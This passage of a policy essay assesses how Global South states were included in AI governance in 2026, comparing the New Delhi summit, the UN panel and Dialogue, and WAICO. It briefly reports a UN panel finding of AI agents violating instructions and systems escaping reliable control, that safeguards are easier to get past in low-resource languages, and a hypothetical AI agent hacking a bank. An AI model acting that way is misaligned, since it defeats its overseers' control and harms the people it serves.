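The report's country types are rough. It covers about 22 of more than 150 economies and describes its capability levels as partly estimates. It puts Uruguay in the weakest group and South Africa in the strongest, although Uruguay ranks higher on both the AI readiness index and the innovation index it uses. Cai and Guan work at Fudan University in Shanghai and published the report for China's World AI Conference. They prioritize capability over seats, which suits the Chinese government because it has technology to offer.

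Cai and Guan's main point holds despite these weaknesses. India wants to be free to build frontier models, while Fiji might be safer if nobody built them. Southern countries also depend on different suppliers, some on American cloud services and others on Chinese infrastructure and open models. Cai and Guan therefore expect looser cooperation on particular subjects, such as affordable computing and data in local languages, rather than a Southern "third pole" beside the great powers any time soon.

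Disagreement among Southern states is a good objection to giving "the South" one seat, but not to including more Southern states. If they all had the same interests, one delegate could speak for all of them, but because they disagree, India cannot represent Fiji. Northern states also disagree about AI, and this is not treated as a reason for France to represent the United States.

The types of state also need different kinds of inclusion. The effectiveness argument applies mainly to sovereignty-shaping states, which could host frontier training. The knowledge argument is strongest for development-first states, where people use AI in conditions that developers rarely test. The legitimacy argument matters most for external-embedding states, because they adopt rules made by others and have little bargaining power.

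### Whether wider access spreads danger

Every extra country with advanced chips and capable models increases the risk of theft, misuse and accidents. A regional centre with 10,000 chips could help African researchers evaluate models, but at the speed assumed above it could also complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days.

In 2023, Tech Policy Press responded to this kind of worry by arguing that AI "is not a weapon of mass destruction; it is software". It called attempts to contain models quixotic and argued that secrecy is often more dangerous than openness, because outsiders can check open code and data for flaws. The contrast between software and weapons is less convincing now that Anthropic has built Mythos. And if outsiders find something dangerous in an open model, its developer can't recall it.

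A state can help make the rules for a technology without possessing it. Countries without nuclear weapons sit on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency and vote on its decisions about inspections. Similarly, Malawi would not need a copy of an AI model to vote on the tests the model must pass. Evaluators need more access, but they can often test a model through a monitored connection to the developer's computers.

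Refusing access also has risks, because people who cannot use a monitored model may download an unmonitored open one. Abungu and colleagues propose that anyone who fine-tunes the most advanced open models should have to assess the risks, report them to a government agency, and get approval before releasing a version that is highly capable and seems dangerous. They admit that most Southern governments lack an agency strong enough to enforce this, but they think India and Singapore could enforce it because both already run effective tax authorities.

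## What changed where more states were included

In 2026, three forums gave Global South states a larger place in AI governance than they had at Bletchley: the New Delhi summit, the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A longer list of participants is weak evidence of greater inclusion, so the table applies five tests to each forum.

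| What changed? | New Delhi summit | UN panel and Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Development and access came first | Frontier dangers and everyday harms together | Development and access came first |
| Agreed text | A voluntary declaration | No negotiated text from the Dialogue | A founding agreement |
| Money | Very large investment pledges, for India | A proposed fund with no named donors | No budget reported |
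| Testing of models | A voluntary library of tools | Advice on testing in local languages | None reported |
| Access to AI | A voluntary charter | A proposal for shared chips | None reported |

Changes that followed wider inclusion may have had other causes. American AI policy also changed between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, and the United States took part in both.

### New Delhi compared with Bletchley

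Delegates to the AI Impact Summit (2026) organised their declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, economic growth and "democratizing AI resources". The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "human rights". At Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm and named testing as one way to prevent it. In New Delhi, they recognised the importance of "security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

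Access got much more attention in New Delhi than it had at Bletchley. Participants agreed that all countries need affordable AI resources to develop and use AI for their citizens. They also "took note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to those resources. In diplomatic language, this means they acknowledged the charter without endorsing it.

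The participants promised to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". At Bletchley they had accepted that national approaches could differ, so the clause changed the emphasis more than the principle. Neither this clause nor the passage on access protects a country whose supplier cuts it off. The United States endorsed the declaration in February, and in June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign users' access to its newest models.

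An early list of endorsers has 87 states, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and a few more states joined later. Twelve of the 87 are African, compared with three African participants at Bletchley. The list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, but not Nigeria, South Africa or Pakistan. A text acceptable to all these governments was unlikely to require much of any of them.

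Most endorsers probably had little influence on the wording at the summit itself. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated on 10 February, matches the adopted text almost word for word, differing only in spelling and grammar. Some governments must have shaped the earlier drafts, but any that first saw the text in New Delhi could only endorse it or decline.

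### Did Southern states push safety aside?

The New Delhi summit had the widest participation and produced the text with the least about danger, which seems to support the fear that including more states weakens safety rules. But the influence of the United States is at least as plausible a cause as that of Global South states. The United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris, but it signed the New Delhi declaration, which praised voluntary measures led by industry. India, as host, also had a strong interest in attracting investment.

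Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted more Southern influence. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) welcome the attention to access and sovereignty in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, but object that the declaration does not address human rights or set up a way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments. They also worry that the South could end up renting models from American companies that advertise them as tools of "sovereignty".

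India gave civil society more room than earlier hosts had by setting up working groups, accrediting outside events and opening the summit to the public. But organisers kept civil society groups out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They trace part of the problem to the lack of a permanent secretariat to carry promises from one host to the next and of an open procedure for choosing hosts.

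Most of the money pledged was for India, the host. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost, while NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* reported that India's IT minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. Companies might have made many of these pledges without a summit, but the pledges could still change India's position considerably, since a country needs data centres, among other things, to train its own models. Mozambique and Fiji endorsed the same declaration, but it contains no funding commitment to either.

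The summit also changed little about how models are tested. Participants recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may adapt. An evaluator in Dhaka may find it useful, but no developer has to submit a model to its tests.

### How the UN chose its panel

Governments had more formal power over the UN's scientific panel than over the New Delhi text. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 experts, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote.

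The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and requested the recorded vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the request. The United States could not block the appointments, whereas a single member can block an admission in the clubs that require unanimity.

Before the vote, Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution that created both bodies, so a Southern government helped originate the agreement. After the appointments, Spain's representative, speaking for both countries, said that AI creates an interdependence requiring rules "that no State can build by itself". El Salvador then co-chaired the Dialogue with Estonia.

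The panel has members from every region, and its first report, published on 1 July 2026, is the best evidence that a widely inclusive body can also address frontier dangers. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists the report's main warnings. The experts found no reliable way to keep control over highly autonomous systems, and growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions. They also addressed unequal power, reporting that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent.

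But the panel reviews existing research and runs no tests of its own. If most research on AI failures comes from rich countries, most of the panel's evidence will too. Southern experts can point out what is missing, but somebody else has to pay for the studies needed to fill those gaps.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. All 193 UN members could attend, so about 30 did not send delegations.

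Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true. An early list of states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration had 87 names. Even if all 30 members absent from Geneva were on that list, the other 57 states on it attended, so at most 106 participants could have been newcomers. He may have meant countries outside the seven initiatives in the UN's earlier count. Whatever he meant, the Dialogue gave many governments their first regular place in the discussion.

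The co-chairs, not the governments, wrote the summary of the meeting. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

1. AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
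3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

This list includes human rights and risk, both of which were missing from New Delhi. That is further evidence that the number of Southern states did not cause the New Delhi omissions. The evidence is limited, however, because two ambassadors can report an emerging agreement more easily than 163 delegations can sign one.

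### What civil society asked of the Dialogue

Southern campaigners wanted different things from Geneva. Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made five demands in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They wanted an end to AI "extractivism", by which they mean taking minerals, energy, water and cheap labour from the South to build AI that others own. They also asked for common but differentiated responsibilities (a principle from climate law), action against corporate impunity, fair rules on data and public investment in computing power. None of the statement's five headings concerns the dangers of frontier models.

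Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), who work on AI policy in Asia, gave those dangers a central place in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*. They called for a permanent group on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. They wanted governments and researchers from the Global Majority to help define the dangers instead of relying on frontier laboratories' definitions. They also argued that when one country's regulator cannot evaluate a model, other countries are at risk too, because a failure it misses may spread.

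Bąk and colleagues also proposed judging the Dialogue's first session by whether it ended with a few workstreams, specific people from different regions to run them, a reporting schedule and a formal route for outside evidence. They suggested learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns having their human rights records examined by the others. The co-chairs' four points include none of these. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and a lack of workstreams would be much harder to excuse after a second session.

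### Four speeches at the General Assembly

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their speeches when leaders gathered in New York in September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He gave the figures in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements that show how differently Southern governments understand inclusion. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that a technology affecting every state needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". On this view, a country's right to a voice does not depend on what it can offer in return, which suits Barbados, a state of fewer than 300,000 people.

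South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo made a similar claim but had minerals to bargain with. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules and connected this to the continent's critical minerals, which he wanted Africans to process at home. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, warned that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". She supported the UN Dialogue and a fund for AI capacity, and mentioned her country's cobalt. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but most of that cobalt goes into batteries, so it gives the government less influence over AI than a similar share of the chip supply would.

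India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said each nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem and promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the South. India and Barbados could both support a UN forum, but Barbados wants common rules that protect small states like itself, while India wants the rules to leave it free to build its own AI. Pakistan is somewhere between the two, because its minister warned about gatekeeping but accepted that frontier development might need to slow.

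### The panel and the summit in Barbados

The panel held its second meeting in Barbados in November, alongside the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports. The panel's main publication was a short report on building AI capacity, released the day before the summit.

The panel's experts argued that a country does not need a frontier model to benefit from AI. It can use existing systems, adapt openly available ones or build narrow tools for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the panel's view that data is more reusable than anything else a country can invest in, but currently attracts the least investment. For example, a set of medical texts in Kiswahili could serve clinics in several countries and remain useful after the model trained on it is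 obsolete.

The panel also reported that people can get past safeguards more easily in some languages with little online text, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. It recommended test sets that native speakers help to write. This recommendation is the clearest effect of inclusion on testing in the three cases, though it is still only advice. Kenyan and other testers had already made the same finding within the small network of safety institutes, and the panel's report brings it into a global scientific body.

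The panel was too hopeful in concluding that countries which develop narrower systems can "sidestep many AI risks". They can avoid risks from systems they choose to use, but not cyberattacks that use someone else's frontier model. Defences against these attacks are also unequal. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

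### What the Bridgetown hosts proposed

On 23 November Guterres and Mottley ended the summit by calling on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year. The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that lack the means to apply them (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country basic computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

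A small Global South state co-hosted a summit that put frontier testing and unequal access on the same agenda. But the final document is an appeal by the hosts. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no firm financial commitments in it and no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to join the framework. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a global capacity fund, but the document names no donors. Even if he raises all of it, the fund would equal little more than 1 per cent of the investment that India's minister claimed for his country in February.

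When asked, Mottley said a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

The switch would protect Barbados from a product it had bought and no longer trusted. It would not protect against an attack launched from elsewhere, where the rule on compensation would matter more. It also would not help if a foreign government turned off a model that Barbadian hospitals had come to rely on. That would require a guarantee of continued service, which is harder to get from a company that must obey its own government.

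### WAICO's rules, votes and money

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later with Guterres present. WAICO's mandate is to coordinate a global framework for AI governance and build capacity in the Global South, according to an opinion article by Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi of Shanghai International Studies University for ECNS (2026), a Chinese state news site.

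*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a June 2026 study by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, describes the proposed organisation as open to any sovereign state, with no test of political values. This membership rule is WAICO's most distinctive feature. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI, by contrast, defined that body by human rights and shared democratic values. WAICO's rule would remove one way of ranking states by standing, because a monarchy and a democracy could join on the same terms. It would also admit governments that use AI against their own citizens without asking them to stop.

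Much less is known about who will make WAICO's decisions and who will fund it. Before the signing, the study scored WAICO one out of five for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The founding agreement supplies some of what was missing, but Chinese state media's accounts of the signing describe only the mandate, not how members will vote or share the costs.

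WAICO's voting rules matter more than its open membership. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the others could outvote China. If decisions require consensus, China could block anything, but so could any other member, including Laos. Votes in proportion to contributions would favour whoever pays most. China also initiated the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block alone any decision that needs three quarters. If China provides most of WAICO's money and staff, it will have influence under any voting rule.

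### A map of fifteen institutions

Guey and colleagues placed WAICO on a map with fourteen other AI governance bodies, laws and declarations. One axis measures how widely membership is open, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for every state. The other measures what each institution emphasises. The researchers scored founding documents 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several themes and calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

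A separate scale records how much organisational machinery exists.

| Institution or text | Orientation | Breadth (0–1) | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
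| Bletchley Declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The study concludes that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. It describes them as the beginning of a second "pole" in AI governance, opposite the Western bodies that stress rights and safety.

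This depends on which score counts as balanced. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and also has a positive score. The researchers treat it as close to the centre, which is defensible because three themes raise the score and only two lower it, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. But if +1 is the balanced position, the UN panel and Dialogue, at 0, lean towards rights and safety. UNESCO's recommendation and the Chinese initiative differ by half a point, the smallest step the coding allows for a single theme.

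The researchers also acknowledge that they did not check whether a second group of coders would give the same scores, and that they judged WAICO by its stated intentions while judging other institutions partly by negotiated law. Four of the five researchers work or study at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they published their scores, so anyone can check their reading. Their finding about development is more reliable. None of the eight Western and like-minded institutions made closing the global divide a central aim, while six of the other seven did.

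They also predicted that WAICO would attract developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies. Only some of the publicly named founders fit this prediction. Laos and Pakistan were neither at Bletchley nor on the early New Delhi list, and Pakistan was unlikely to seek a larger role through an Indian summit. But Indonesia and China itself were at Bletchley, and Russia belongs to the G20 and endorsed its AI principles.

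### Can China speak for the Global South?

Hao and Liu argue that most Southern countries see AI more as an opportunity than as a danger, and that China has responded with practical help. Their best evidence is a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which China proposed and 143 countries, a large majority of UN members, co-sponsored. But an American-led resolution on safe AI had attracted more than 120 co-sponsors a few months earlier, so many governments evidently supported both. Co-sponsoring China's resolution on training and infrastructure does not mean that they accepted China as their spokesman.

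WAICO's size also limits the claim. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, and WAICO's founders would make up little more than a fifth of them even if all the founders belonged to the group, which Russia does not. Brazil, India and South Africa also want to lead, and Southern governments disagreed in their September speeches about how much regulation they want. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance, while President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention.

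The material help is modest so far. China has promised 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. That is seven or eight places per country each year if they are divided equally among the Group of 77's members. This would help a ministry with no AI specialists, but it will not produce a national testing laboratory. Freely available Chinese models probably do more to improve access to AI, and companies were publishing those before WAICO existed.

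Defenders of China's role can answer that Western governments had years to make development a central purpose of their institutions and did not. They can also say that a country dependent on American suppliers gains from having an alternative, because each supplier then has to offer better terms. Both points are fair even if China is acting out of self-interest.

The objection is that a country can exchange dependence on the United States for dependence on China and still have no say. China builds frontier models, hosts WAICO and opposes export controls partly because they are aimed mainly at China. Hao and Liu write that safety "must not become a pretext for decoupling". Many Southern governments would agree, but the principle also protects Chinese companies. A useful test will be whether WAICO ever adopts a rule that most members want and China does not, such as requiring Chinese developers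 to share test results with the countries that use their models.

### Pressure to choose a bloc

Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher in Geneva, thinks states with little capacity are being offered a choice of patron. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), he describes the competing models of AI governance on display that July. The UN held its Dialogue, and China launched WAICO. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American standards body. The United States was running Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals that admits countries according to their political alignment.

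Schoemaker mainly objects to how promoters present these options to poorer states. They treat the future of AI as settled, so the only decision left seems to be whose system to join. Europe can resist because it has a large market and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make advanced chips, but for a poorer state, he writes, the choice becomes "accept this patron or that one".

The membership lists suggest that the pressure is weaker in diplomacy than this implies. Indonesia and Kazakhstan endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside the United States in February and helped to found WAICO in July. Neither text prevented them from signing the other, and a government can sign several voluntary declarations because they impose few obligations.

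Countries are more likely to have to choose a side when they buy hardware than when they join forums. A ministry that builds its records system on one company's cloud cannot easily move it to another, and the supplier's government may forbid the ministry to use a rival's equipment. A country could therefore belong to every forum and still have only one practical source of computing power.

Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government lists what it depends on at each level, from chips to applications, and reduces the most dangerous dependencies first. It would also use several suppliers and write contracts that let it move its data and software. This is sensible for Brazil or Indonesia, but a country with a handful of procurement officers may not be able to negotiate such a contract, and a large supplier may not bother to bid for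 it.

### Pooling capacity within a region

Schoemaker proposes that poorer states pool their capacity regionally. Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* describes how this could work in Africa, through joint purchasing, shared standards, regional computing and energy infrastructure, and compatible rules on data. Since the 1980s, a group of small Caribbean states has bought medicines through a common service, which gets lower prices than each island could alone. A similar service could include Mottley's kill switch in a contract for a whole region, whereas a supplier might refuse if Barbados asked alone.

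Joint purchasing would strengthen buyers without requiring them to join either great power's organisation. It also fits what regional forums already want. Diane Coyle, a researcher on the Cambridge study of four such forums, told the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) that they are "asserting co-design rights in global governance, not just accepting rules written elsewhere". However, their documents set out this ambition more clearly than the means of achieving it. The African Union's strategy and ASEAN's guide each score only two out of five on the mapping study's scale of organisational machinery.

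The regional chip pools proposed at Bridgetown would also have limits, because the chips would still come from a few foreign companies under foreign export laws. Pooling would lower what states pay for chips more than it would reduce their dependence on those suppliers. The panel's advice suggests starting with data and tests. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could share one set of Kiswahili safety tests without needing an export licence.

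Pooling resources can also create a hierarchy within a region. Someone has to host the data centre, decide whose work runs first and choose which languages to work on next. If Kenya or South Africa hosted the machines and also made those decisions, Malawi would still depend on a more powerful state, though one in its own region. A regional service would need to publish its rules for sharing computing time and give smaller members a vote on how to change them.
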